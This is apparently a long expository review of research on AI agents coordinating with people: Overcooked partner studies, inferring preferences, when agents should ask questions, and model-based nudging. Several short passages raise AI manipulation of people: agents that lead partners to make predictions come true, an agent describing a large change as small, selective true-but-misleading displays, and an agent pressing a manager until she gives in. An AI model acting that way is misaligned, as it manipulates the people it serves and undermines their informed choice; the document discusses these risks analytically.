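Training with weak partners can also prepare an agent to work with people. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), agents trained with varied, suboptimal partners coordinated well with 40 human players, though human-agent teams generally scored lower than teams of two agents.

### Results and complaints from human players

The newer agents did better than their rivals when paired with people. In a study with 119 participants, teams with TALENTS scored higher than teams with GAMMA or with an agent trained directly on the simulated population. Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play with six agents in two kitchens. CECP scored highest, although it had never trained in those kitchens and four of the other five agents had. Players also rated it more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. In Wang and colleagues'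 study, 36 people played eight consecutive games with each of four agents. They averaged 63.5 points a game with CooT, or about three soups, against 53.0 with the MEP agent, and half of them chose CooT as the best partner.

Each team tested its own method, and no study had people play with more than one of the three new agents. The studies also compared agents with one another rather than with a person working alone, so they can't establish augmentation or synergy.

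The player comments that Wang and colleagues collected are less favorable to CooT than its scores. The 36 players made 13 negative comments about CooT, compared with 11 about the MEP agent and 19 and 21 about two other agents. Several players complained that CooT blocked their way. Others noticed that it stood holding a plate when no soup was ready, or that it wouldn't add an onion to a pot that already had some. One wrote that it "Always wanted to achieve its purpose no matter what," and another reported that the two of them often stood looking at each other for a long while.

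Nine comments mentioned CooT adapting, compared with three to five for each of the other agents. But players rated its adaptivity only 3.1 on average, against 2.9 for the MEP agent. Some of CooT's lead in points may therefore come from cooking better rather than from understanding its partner better.

### Telling inability from preference

An agent that sees a person avoid a task can't tell whether she prefers not to do it or is unable to. If someone always leaves the heavy box to the robot, she may prefer lighter work, or she may have a bad back. People have the same difficulty with agents. A player who sees an agent ignore a half-full pot can't tell whether it has learned to avoid such pots or is unable to use them.

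In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) estimate a partner's abilities separately. Their agent makes guesses about what its partner can do, simulates how the two of them would carry out the task if each guess were right, and keeps the guesses whose simulations resemble what happened. Because abilities carry over between tasks, the agent can use what it learned about its partner in one kitchen when it plans for another.

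They tested the inference on 225 games played by 15 people who were barred from certain actions, such as handling vegetables. The first version compared each guess with a single optimal plan, which people seldom followed, so it rejected almost every guess and often inferred nothing. A second version used a range of plausible plans instead and cut the error by 41–48%, depending on what the players couldn't do.

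An agent that knows its partner's abilities may still be unable to predict the partner's plan. In simulated Overcooked games, once the agent knew what its partner could do, it gave the partner fewer impossible jobs, but its plans matched the partner's hardly any better than before. Several plans were about equally good, and the partner's abilities didn't determine which one it would follow.

### Learning what the person wants

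Overcooked simplifies the problem in one important way, because both players know that they want soup delivered. An assistance game drops that assumption. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person and the agent share a reward function $R(s, a, h; \theta)$, but only the person knows $\theta$, which stands for what she wants. The agent starts with a range of possibilities for $\theta$ and treats her action $h$ as evidence:

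$$P(\theta \mid h) \propto P(h \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

The agent's score depends on what its human partner wants, so it has a reason to find out, and to avoid drastic actions until it does. She also has a reason to make her wishes clear, for example by demonstrating a task more slowly than usual.

The inference is only as good as $P(h \mid \theta)$, the assumption about how someone with a given goal behaves. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call such an assumption a forward model. An inverse model reasons the other way, from behaviour to goals. Designers often assume that people are rational apart from some random error:

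$$P(h \mid \theta) \propto e^{\beta\, Q_\theta(h)}$$

Here $Q_\theta(h)$ measures how well action $h$ serves the goal $\theta$. If $\beta$ is large, people almost always pick the best action, and if $\beta$ is zero, they choose at random.

An agent that sets $\beta$ too high will interpret a person's mistakes as preferences. Suppose it is 90% confident that the purchasing manager values references, and it assumes that a manager who doesn't value them never calls. It then sees her send off an order without calling. If it assumes that a manager who values references calls 99% of the time, its confidence drops to 8%. But in the earlier example, she made the calls unprompted only 30% of the time. An agent that used the 30% figure would lower its confidence only to 86%. The first agent might stop preparing for the calls, which would make her even less likely to call and seem to confirm that she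 doesn't value references.

### People as planners with limited computation

A more realistic forward model would also explain why she doesn't call. Ho and Griffiths want forward models that predict accurately and work in new situations, but they find that most theories do only one. Expected utility theory, which treats people as rational, applies to any choice but is often wrong. Psychologists have documented many shortcuts and biases that describe behavior better in particular situations, but it is hard to know in advance which ones a new situation will trigger.

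Machine learning can improve predictions of people's choices if there is enough data. In a 2015 competition to predict choices between gambles, with 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, psychological models tended to beat standard machine-learning methods. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning won. With more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing psychological theory. A mixture of classic theories, whose details were fitted to the data, matched the network's accuracy with far less data. An agent rarely has thousands of observations of its partner, so it benefits from starting with psychological theory.

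Resource rationality tries to keep the generality of the rational model while allowing for human limits. It assumes that people make good use of the time, memory and attention they have. Roughly, a person uses the way of deciding, $m$, that gives the best result after subtracting the cost of thinking:

$$m^{*} = \arg\max_{m}\; \big(\mathbb{E}[U \mid m] - \text{cost}(m)\big)$$

Suppose comparing all ten suppliers would improve the manager's choice by 3 points over comparing three of them, but require 5 points of effort, so she compares only three. An agent that doesn't model effort might conclude that she dislikes the other seven. If the agent knows how much effort the comparison takes, it can offer to do it for her, or work out which way of presenting the options would help her most, as agents that compute nudges do.

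A person's preferences and the effort a task takes can explain the same behaviour. A manager who skips reference calls may find phoning easy but care little about references, or care a lot about them but find phoning exhausting. Watching her skip more calls won't show which is true, so the agent would have to ask her or see what she does when calling becomes easier.

### People who change because of the agent

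A model that gets a person's goals, abilities and limits right can still go out of date, because the person adapts to the agent. Carroll and colleagues noticed that people learned to keep out of the way of self-play agents that didn't yield, which models trained to imitate people couldn't do. They suspect this is why self-play agents did less badly with people than with those models in simulation.

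*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports a similar change in people who played Overcooked with an AI. Over repeated games, they made a growing share of the deliveries, while the team's score stayed about the same. A partner model fitted to the first games would have been wrong about the last ones, and tracking the score would not have revealed the change.

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, studied what happens when both sides adapt. In their version of Overcooked, two players have to settle on one of three recipes without communicating. Agents from existing methods succeeded about 95% of the time with partners who stuck to one recipe, but only 35% to 56% of the time with partners who adapted. When both players adjust at once, each can keep switching to the recipe the other has just abandoned. Training two adaptive agents together didn't solve this. They always succeeded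 with each other, but only 19% of the time with partners they hadn't trained with.

NestRL trains agents in layers. Agents in the first layer each stick to a recipe. Agents in the second layer learn to adapt to them, mostly by waiting to see which recipe the partner picks. The final agent trains with the second-layer agents, which no longer learn but still adjust to their partner within a game. It succeeded 82% of the time with adaptive partners it had not encountered before. With 25 people, it completed 79.6% of deliveries, compared with 52.0% for the strongest existing method (p = 0.024).

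The agent probably succeeded largely because it took the lead. In games with simulated partners, it committed to a recipe first about 80% of the time, and the partner adopted its recipe in 84% of those games. In a variant where partners could make only some of the recipes, it learned to pick up one ingredient and watch how the partner reacted before deciding on a recipe.

This works if people adapt the way the second layer does. Someone who also insists on leading would be harder to coordinate with. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner.

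Taking the lead also makes the partner easier to predict. If an agent predicts that its partner will make the tomato salad, then picks up a tomato to get her to follow, the prediction comes true partly because of the agent. An accurate prediction is therefore poor evidence of what she would have chosen by herself. NestRL's agent learned to lead without being told to, and other researchers have used recorded Overcooked games to train agents to influence their partners deliberately.

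## How an agent decides when and what to ask

When an agent can't tell from a person's behaviour what she wants or knows, it can ask her. But a question takes up her time and may interrupt something more important. Researchers therefore hold that the agent should ask only if the answer is likely to improve the result enough to justify the interruption.

### Weighing a question against its cost

Horvitz developed this approach at Microsoft Research with a program called LookOut, described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then create an appointment in her calendar, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

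The best choice depends on how good or bad each outcome would be. Horvitz scores outcomes from 0 to 1, and the scores below are illustrative.

| | She wants an appointment | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Create it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

If $p$ is the probability that she wants an appointment, creating one has an expected value of $p$, asking has $0.7 + 0.2p$, and doing nothing has $1 - 0.6p$. The program should do nothing if $p$ is below 37.5%, ask if it is between 37.5% and 87.5%, and create the appointment if it is higher. A needless question does more harm when she is concentrating on something else. If that lowered the score for a needless question from 0.7 to 0.5, the program should do nothing unless $p$ was above 50%.

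Timing also affects how disruptive a question is. Horvitz found that people wanted to read a message before accepting help with it, and wanted more time for longer messages, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with them. If the user didn't respond to a question, LookOut apologised and disappeared.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same principle to language-model agents that choose among many possible questions. For each question $q$, the agent considers the possible answers $y$ and estimates how well it could do after each one. It then compares the average with the best it can do now:

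$$\text{NetVoI}(q) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid q)\, V(b_y) - V(b) - c$$

Here $V(b)$ is the expected value of the agent's best action given its current beliefs $b$, $b_y$ stands for its beliefs after answer $y$, and $c$ is the penalty for asking. The agent asks the question with the highest net value and stops when no question has a positive net value.

Suppose an agent must choose between a cheap supplier and a fast one, and it thinks there is a 70% chance that the purchasing manager can wait for the cheap one. The right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one 4. Picking the cheap supplier without asking is worth 8.2 on average, and picking after a correct answer is worth 10. Asking therefore adds 1.8, and the agent should ask if interrupting the manager would lose less than that. If the wrong choice would halt a production line and be worth −40, asking would add 15, although the agent is just as certain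 as before. An agent that followed a rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 80%" would treat both cases the same.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the language model supplied all the probabilities, including those of the user's possible answers, and the experimenters set the penalty for asking a question. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that helps only together with another.

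### How quickly an answer loses its value

An answer is worth less if it comes after the agent has done work that depends on it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this loss by removing a detail from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplying it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps it would normally need. The table gives results from one set of tasks, in which agents had to use software tools. Each score is the share of cases in which the agent succeeded in at least one of three tries.

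| When the agent got the missing detail | Detail about the goal | Detail about which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the steps | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that misunderstands the goal goes wrong from the start, so it needs answers about the goal early. Agents that lacked the right data source could partly compensate by exploring. A very late answer about data seems to have done more harm than good, though the groups were small. But on a set of coding tasks, supplying a missing rule after 90% of the steps still raised the score from 0.56 to 0.68.

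The agents asked at poor times when left to decide for themselves. In 300 sessions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question from GPT-5.2 and Claude came about halfway through on average, which is too late for most questions about the goal. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

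Records of everyday use don't show whether agents ask at the right time. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

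### Searching, working or asking

An agent can sometimes find the answer without asking anyone. Anthropic distinguishes questions that an agent can answer through its own research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can answer, and says that training its models to tell them apart is a challenge. Often the agent can't know in advance which kind of question it faces. For example, the longest acceptable delivery time for a purchase might be in the records of earlier orders, or the manager might never have written it down.

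*When Should AI Agents Ask?* models this problem for several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent handles one task, such as a purchase, and lacks one detail that it needs. In each period it can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing detail, or wait. It can also have a question waiting for the manager, who is available in any given period with probability $a$ and can then answer one question. A central controller makes all these decisions. It describes each task by three things:

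- $x$, the amount of independent work left
- $k$, the number of searches that have failed
- $z$, which records whether the missing detail is unresolved, unresolved with a question pending, or resolved

The controller tries to minimise the sum of four penalties. Each unfinished task adds $w$ per period of delay, and each search adds $c$. Each question submitted adds $\kappa$ for the interruption, and each answer adds $\eta$ for the manager's time.

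A failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer at all. If they contain it with probability $p$, and one search would then find it with probability $\alpha$, the chance that the next search succeeds after $k$ failures is

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30. If it fails, the probability that the answer is in the records drops from 0.60 to 0.43, so a second search has a 0.21 chance of success. If that fails too, a third search has a 0.14 chance.

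Suppose the agent has no other work and the manager is available half the time. A period of delay and an answer each cost 1, and a search costs 0.1. The table assumes that submitting a question costs 3 and compares asking now with searching once more and asking only if the search fails. The last column gives the highest submission cost at which asking now would still be better.

| Failed searches | Chance that the next succeeds | Expected cost of asking now | Expected cost of searching once more first | Ask now if submitting costs at most |
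|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 5.48 | 5.06 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 5.66 | 5.67 | 3.06 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 5.81 | 6.22 | 5.96 |

The agent should therefore search once and ask if that fails, though asking is then only slightly better than searching again. If the penalty for submitting a question were 1, it should ask immediately, and if the penalty were 8, it should ask after three failures.

The agent should also keep searching after it has asked, whenever the manager is unavailable. Finding the answer would save her a reply and avoid an average wait of two periods, together worth 3. Another search is worthwhile as long as $3\,q(k)$ exceeds 0.1, which is true until five searches have failed.

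### Why having other work can justify asking earlier

In the model, an agent can have more reason to ask the manager when it has other work to do. Suppose a single search settles whether the records contain the answer, they contain it half the time, and submitting a question now costs 1, with the other costs as before.

| | Expected cost of searching first | Expected cost of asking first |
|---|---|---|
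| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent has nothing else to do, waiting for the manager wastes its time, so it should search the records first. If it still has to compute delivery costs, it can do so while she answers, whereas a search would delay that work. The chance that she has to answer rises from 50% to 75% if the agent asks first, but asking first is still slightly better overall.

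The result depends on the agent being able to withdraw its question if it finds the answer first. If it had to stop searching once it had asked, it would do better to search before asking. The ability to withdraw questions lowers the total cost but also leads the agent to ask more of them, so a designer who judged agents by how few questions they asked would reject it.

### Several agents and one manager

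*When Should AI Agents Ask?* proves that no score calculated from each task separately is always optimal for deciding which waiting question a manager should answer first. Such a score would be based on the question's urgency and how likely the agent is to find the answer itself.

The proof uses an example with three purchases and a manager who can answer one question per period. Delaying purchase A costs 4 per period, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its missing detail. Delaying B costs 1 per period, and a search has a 10% chance. Delaying C costs 0.5 per period, but only the manager knows its missing detail. The table gives the expected total cost for each question she could answer first.

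| Waiting questions | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B waiting, she should answer A, because it is urgent and delaying B does little harm. Once C is waiting too, she should answer B and leave A's agent to search, since the search will probably succeed and free her to answer C next. Nothing about A or B has changed, so a score based on each purchase alone can't give the right order in both cases.

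The best plan therefore depends on all the tasks together, but the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. The paper's Pairwise Coordination Policy approximates the best plan in four steps:

1. It calculates the lowest expected cost $V_i$ of each task if that task had the manager to itself.
2. It calculates the lowest expected cost $V_{ij}$ of each pair of tasks if the two shared her.
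3. It subtracts to find what sharing her costs that pair, $\Delta_{ij} = V_{ij} - V_i - V_j$.
4. In every period, it considers plans for what each agent should do and which question the manager should answer. It adds each plan's immediate cost to the estimated future cost, which is the sum of all the $V_i$ and $\Delta_{ij}$ for the situation the plan leads to, and picks the cheapest.

For example, suppose the manager is available half the time and two agents can do nothing until she answers. If each period of delay reduces the value of one task by 4 and the other by 1, she should first answer the agent whose task loses 4. The other agent then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing her reduces the total value by an average of 2.

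On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and never exceeded it by more than 1.87%. On average, its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 31% lower than that of asking in random order, and 29% lower than that of having each agent finish its other work, search once and then ask.

The pairwise prices account for less than half of that saving. The same policy with every price set to zero was only 1.24% above the optimum, so when there are few tasks, weighing each task's own costs properly is nearly enough. The prices matter more when many agents compete for the same person, saving 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

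The policy also needs estimates of how often the manager is available and how likely searches are to succeed. Wrong estimates raised the average gap to at most 0.74%, but in one case the cost was 10% above the optimum.

### Proposals that a person can evaluate

Agents often ask for approval of something they have prepared, such as an edit or a plan. The manager then has to work out whether it is any good. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, argue that an agent should take this effort into account, since people may turn down a good proposal because it is too hard to check. They model the probability that someone accepts as

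$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]\big)$$

Here $\Delta V$ is how much the proposal would improve things by her own standards, and $d$ is how far it departs from the current state. The function $g$ converts that distance into difficulty, $\rho$ measures how strongly difficulty deters her, and $\beta$ measures how consistently she responds to the balance of improvement and difficulty. The function $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability.

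Suppose $\beta = 1$, $\rho = 0.3$ and difficulty grows with the square of distance. Replacing one supplier has a distance of 1 and a gain of 2, and the manager accepts with probability 0.85. Reorganising all her suppliers has a distance of 4 and a gain of 4, and she accepts with probability 0.31. The small change has the higher expected gain, 1.7 compared with 1.2, although the large one is worth twice as much if she accepts it.

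The agent can also learn from a refusal. However much she dislikes checking things, she will probably accept a tiny change and reject an enormous one, so the agent learns little about $\rho$ from either response. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative proposal is one she is more likely to reject than accept. In one of their examples, she is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal at a distance of 2, but the most informative distance is about 3, where she would accept about 17% of the time.

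Their planning program, PROSE-PLAN, considers how each possible response would change its beliefs and what it could then propose. In a simulated task with five proposals, it brought users to their preferred goal 51.5% of the time, compared with 21.5% for a similar planner that considered only the next response. In another task, it succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a version that planned equally far ahead but didn't account for what it would learn from the first response. Most of the gain therefore came from including that learning in the plan.

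PROSE-PLAN's advantage appeared only when proposals were hard to evaluate and easy, generic suggestions weren't good enough. When proposals were easier to evaluate, it did no better than simpler planners and sometimes did worse. The simulated users also behaved exactly as the formula describes, which real people may not. The planner's only penalty for a rejected proposal is a lost turn, which is too small to discourage wasting a user's time on proposals she is likely to reject.

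### Forecasting the work a request creates

Counting an agent's questions isn't enough to measure how much they burden the user, because some take a second to answer and others take an hour. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) evaluates how agents use a limited budget of a user's attention, using both the number of questions and people's judgements of how burdensome the exchanges are.

An agent would ideally know how much burden a question will place on a person before asking it. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can forecast this burden. The study used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales, such as mental demand, effort and frustration. The 162 participants wrote emails, shopped on a website or solved a mystery with a chatbot. Everyone did a basic version of their task, a more complex version,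 and one made harder by poor presentation. Agents running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then forecast the participants' ratings.

Forecasts were most accurate when the agent imagined being a person and carried out the task before rating it. Their correlation with people's average ratings reached 0.83 in the chatbot task. Part of that correlation may come from easy distinctions between the scales, since it is easy to guess that writing an email takes little physical effort.

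The forecasts were less reliable for choosing between two ways of making a request. People found the badly presented website harder to use than the more complex one, with total scores of 201 and 158 out of 600. The agent predicted the opposite order, with scores of 150 and 185. An agent that relied on this forecast would give people the version they found harder. The agent also underestimated the load of the complex version for emails, predicting 92 when people averaged 318. Kuo and colleagues show that adjusting forecasts to match known human ratings reduces errors of scale, but applying the same adjustment to both versions can't correct the wrong ranking.

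### Giving the person the part they do best

An agent can also reduce the burden by asking for less. It could ask the manager only for the longest delivery time she can accept, rather than ask her to compare four suppliers and choose one. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* tests this approach with language-model agents. The agents extracted the quotes, calculated the costs and chose the suppliers, while a simulated manager gave only the delivery limit. They made all 640 choices correctly.

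Some experiments suggest that people and AI do better together when they divide the work, and requests like this are one way to divide it. But the manager shouldn't do everything she does better than the agent. She might find an old order faster than any agent could, but her time is scarce, and only she can say what she would accept. In that test, when the manager was rarely available and searches were costly, agents using the pairwise policy searched 3.6 times and asked 3.0 questions per set of four tasks. Without the prices, they asked four questions and never searched.

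Claude Code stops for a similar mixture of reasons. In Anthropic's data, 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, which is often a matter of preference, and 12% were to request missing credentials or access. Another 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results, some of which an agent with the right access might get itself.

### What these models assume away

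*When Should AI Agents Ask?* assumes that every answer is correct, but a manager who knows what she prefers may still misremember a deadline. In the earlier example, a correct answer about whether she could wait for the cheap supplier was worth 1.8. If her answers were right only 80% of the time, asking would be worth 0.6, and at 70% it would be worth nothing, because the agent's own guess would be just as good. The model also leaves out the option of proceeding on a guess and redoing the work if the guess is wrong, which is often better than waiting for an answer.

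The model also leaves out fatigue, so the tenth question burdens the manager no more than the first, and her answers never get worse. Her availability is random from one period to the next, whereas people tend to sit down and answer several questions at once. An agent that expected this might save its questions for her next session.

The manager in this model also cannot refuse a question. Each question can go to her only once, so the model leaves out the choice of whether to ask again after she ignores it. LookOut did have a rule for being ignored, which was to withdraw. If a designer treated refusal as only a delay, an agent could conclude that it should keep asking until she gave in.

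The models also leave out how the agent words its request. "Shall I go ahead with the usual supplier?" makes it easier to agree than "Which of these suppliers do you prefer?" does. In the model by Zhu and colleagues, an agent can make a proposal easier to accept by making it smaller, but a real agent could also describe a large change as a small one. PROSE-PLAN is rewarded for how much the user values the final result, not for getting her to agree. However, it learns what she values partly from what she accepts, so if she agreed because of the wording, it would wrongly treat her agreement as a preference.

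## How an agent can design a nudge from a model of human choice

An agent can influence a person's choice by how it presents information, as well as by how it words a question. Suppose the purchasing manager has to choose between five suppliers, and the agent has collected five figures on each. She won't read all 25, so the agent can put six at the top of the page. Which six it picks will affect how long she spends and which supplier she chooses. A human designer would probably pick them by intuition, but an agent with a model of how she decides can predict the effect of each selection and use the best one.

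### Turning a nudge into a calculation

Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020), in *Optimal nudging*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Model the person's decision as a series of small mental steps, each of which improves her information but takes effort.
2. List the changes the designer could make, such as making some facts easier to look up.
3. Write an objective that scores what she would do after each change.
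4. Search for the change with the highest score.

In symbols, the designer looks for

$$\tilde{M}^{*} = \arg\max_{\tilde{M}} f(\tilde{M}; \theta)$$

Here $\tilde{M}$ is the decision as the person faces it after a change, $f$ is the objective, and $\theta$ is the true facts, which the designer knows but the person doesn't.

The first step relies on resource rationality. At any moment, a person can look up another fact or stop and choose. Callaway and colleagues assume that she looks up a fact when doing so would be worth the effort even if she had to choose immediately afterwards.

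For example, suppose she must choose one of several lottery tickets, each of which pays an amount that depends on the colour of a ball. She currently expects each ticket to pay 75 points on average. One hidden payoff, for a colour with a 50% chance, is equally likely to be 35 or 115. If she looks it up, her estimate for that ticket becomes either 55 or 95. She would take the ticket at 95 and otherwise choose another worth 75, so her choice would be worth 85 on average, a gain of 10 points from looking. A second hidden payoff has the same two possible values, but its colour has a 10% chance. Looking it up would move her estimate only to 71 or 79 and gain her 2 points on average. If she loses 3 points for each look, she will check the first payoff and skip the second. If a nudge reduces the loss for the second to 1 point, she will check that too.

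The 2020 experiment used a game of this kind, with six options and three colours. The 150 participants gave up one point per click to uncover payoffs, some of which took several clicks. Uncovering everything took about 36 points on average, and a program could reduce this total by 6 points. It placed the reductions where the model predicted they would help most in half the games, and at random in the other half. People averaged 89.66 points with the model-based reductions and 81.55 with the random ones. Of the 8.1-point difference, only 0.5 came from using fewer points on clicks, and the rest came from better choices. Every game included some reductions, so the experiment measures only the benefit of using the model to place them rather than placing them at random.

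### The basket experiment

The same researchers published a larger set of experiments in 2023. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) describes the rules of the game. Players see a table with five prizes as rows and five baskets as columns. Each prize is worth a certain number of points, and each cell hides how many of that row's prize are in that column's basket, from 0 to 10. Players can uncover a cell for 2 points. They then pick a basket and earn the total value of its prizes, minus the points they used to uncover cells. Picking without uncovering any cells earns 150 points on average.

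Six cells were already visible when each game began. In the random condition, all six were random. In the extreme condition, three were random and three showed the most extreme values in the table. In the optimal condition, three were random and the cognitive model selected the other three to maximise the player's expected result. Each person played ten games in each condition. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) reports that the original players scored an average of 163 points in the random condition, 170 in the extreme and 175 in the optimal.

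Even without a model, a sensible designer might show the extreme values, so the last 5 points are the better measure of what the model adds. An extreme value can mislead, as an invented example shows.

| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize A (20 points each) | 9 | 7 |
| Prize B (10 points each) | 2 | 8 |
| Total value | 200 | 220 |

The player knows that hidden numbers average 5, so she expects 150 points from either basket. Suppose the designer can show her one cell before she chooses. If she sees the 9, she expects 230 points from Basket 1, picks it and gets 200. If she sees the 7, she expects 190 from Basket 2, picks it and gets 220. Because the designer knows the whole table, he can tell that showing her the 7 leads to the better choice, even though it is the lower number.

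A seller who wanted to get rid of Basket 1 could deliberately show her the 9 without telling her anything false. The 2020 paper lists three possible objectives: the probability that the person picks a particular option, the value of whatever she picks, and that value minus the effort of deciding. The same search works for all three. Callaway and colleagues used the last, and they argue that having to write the objective down makes a nudge more transparent, though this holds only for people who get to see the objective.

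An agent that knows the whole table could tell the player which basket is best, and she would probably score higher. A nudge makes more sense when the agent knows the facts but isn't sure how much she cares about each of them. That uncertainty also makes the nudge harder to compute, because the objective depends on what she cares about. The game avoids this problem by printing the value of each prize on the screen. Her clicks also make her thinking visible, whereas a designer outside the laboratory would have to infer it from her behaviour. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty of inferring people's thinking, but suggest that even a much simplified model may be good enough to produce helpful nudges.

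### Why people follow some nudges and ignore others

The 2023 experiments also tested three familiar nudges in versions of the game with different numbers of baskets and prizes. The figures below for the original players come from Cherep and colleagues.

| Nudge | What people did | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A default basket, the one with the most prizes regardless of their value | 88% took it, compared with 51% who picked that basket anyway | 161 | 175 |
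| A suggested basket, chosen at random | 35% took it when the suggestion came early, 25% when it came late | 171 | 171 (early), 174 (late) |
| Cheaper clicks for one prize, chosen at random | 94% looked there first if it was the most valuable prize, 57% if it wasn't | 168 | 175 |

People mostly accepted the default when it was a basket with many prizes, which is a good guess and saves effort at little risk. Most turned down random suggestions, which are worth much less.

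This doesn't fit the common explanation that nudges work on people who aren't thinking. *Nudges for Thinkers* argues against it and treats people as active reasoners. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review from October 2026, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it promotes, not on whether they decide automatically or deliberately, or whether they are told about the nudge. If so, an agent loses little by telling the manager why six figures are at the top of her page.

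But people may also reason about a nudge's designer. If the manager notices that the agent always highlights delivery times, she may conclude that the company cares about them and choose accordingly. Callaway and colleagues note that their method does not account for what people infer from a nudge, so its predictions could be wrong for someone who guesses the designer's goal.

### Helping someone who discounts the future steeply

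The basket game takes a minute, and the hard part is finding the right option. In other tasks, people know what to do but struggle to keep doing it. Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, study tasks such as physical therapy for an injured shoulder, which take weeks of effort to show results. They model the patient as a planner who weighs the effort against the recovery but may give too little weight to the future. An agent then decides when to intervene and what to intervene on.

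The weight she gives the future is her discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. A point tomorrow is worth $\gamma$ points to her today, a point in two days $\gamma^2$, and so on. If every session brings her one step closer, their formula for the value of continuing with $d$ days left becomes

$$V(d) = r\,\gamma^{d} - c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{d}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r$ is the reward at the end and $c$ is the cost of each day's effort. Suppose the programme lasts ten days, each day costs 1, recovery is worth 20, and quitting is worth 0. Without discounting, finishing is worth 10. At a discount factor of 0.8, the recovery feels like only 2.1 today, while the ten days of effort feel like 4.5. The programme is worth about −2.3 to her, and she quits. At 0.9 the figures are 7.0 and 6.5, so the programme is worth about +0.5, and she continues.

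The table shows several changes that would each be enough to keep her going.

| Change | Value of continuing with ten days left |
|---|---|
| None (discount factor 0.8) | −2.3 |
| Raise the discount factor to 0.9 | +0.5 |
| Cut the daily cost from 1 to 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Raise the final reward from 20 to 45 | +0.4 |
| Shorten the programme to seven days | +0.2 |

A bigger reward at the end is a poor way to motivate someone who discounts the future this steeply, and even doubling it to 40 would not be enough. Nofshin and colleagues let their agent try to change the discount factor or the daily burden instead. It could raise the discount factor by guiding her to imagine a future event as if it were happening now, which psychologists call episodic future thinking. It could make the effort feel less burdensome by offering a badge, an encouraging message or cash, although cash would be an incentive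 rather than a nudge.

The agent doesn't have to intervene every day. In the next table, an intervention raises her discount factor from 0.8 to 0.9 for one day only, because the paper assumes that effects are temporary.

| Days left | Value without intervention | Value with intervention | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −3.3 | −1.5 | Nothing, because she would quit anyway |
| 10 | −2.3 | +0.5 | Intervene |
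| 8 | −0.8 | +2.9 | Intervene |
| 7 | +0.2 | +4.3 | Nothing, because she continues by herself |

The agent can therefore get her through a ten-day programme by intervening three times, with ten, nine and eight days left. Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best policy in their model always has up to three stretches: one where help is useless or would lose the agent more than it gains, one where the agent should intervene, and one where she needs no help. If the agent gains 5 when she finishes and loses 2 with each intervention, it shouldn't start with ten days left, because three interventions would lose it 6. It should help someone with nine days left, who needs only two.

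The agent also has to work out what is stopping her. A patient with a discount factor of 0.9 who finds each session slightly more unpleasant, with an unpleasantness of 1.2 a day, would also quit on the first day. An exercise in imagining the future might do little for her, while making the sessions easier would help a lot. The agent has to find this out within tens or hundreds of interactions, before she gives up, so it needs a model with few unknowns.

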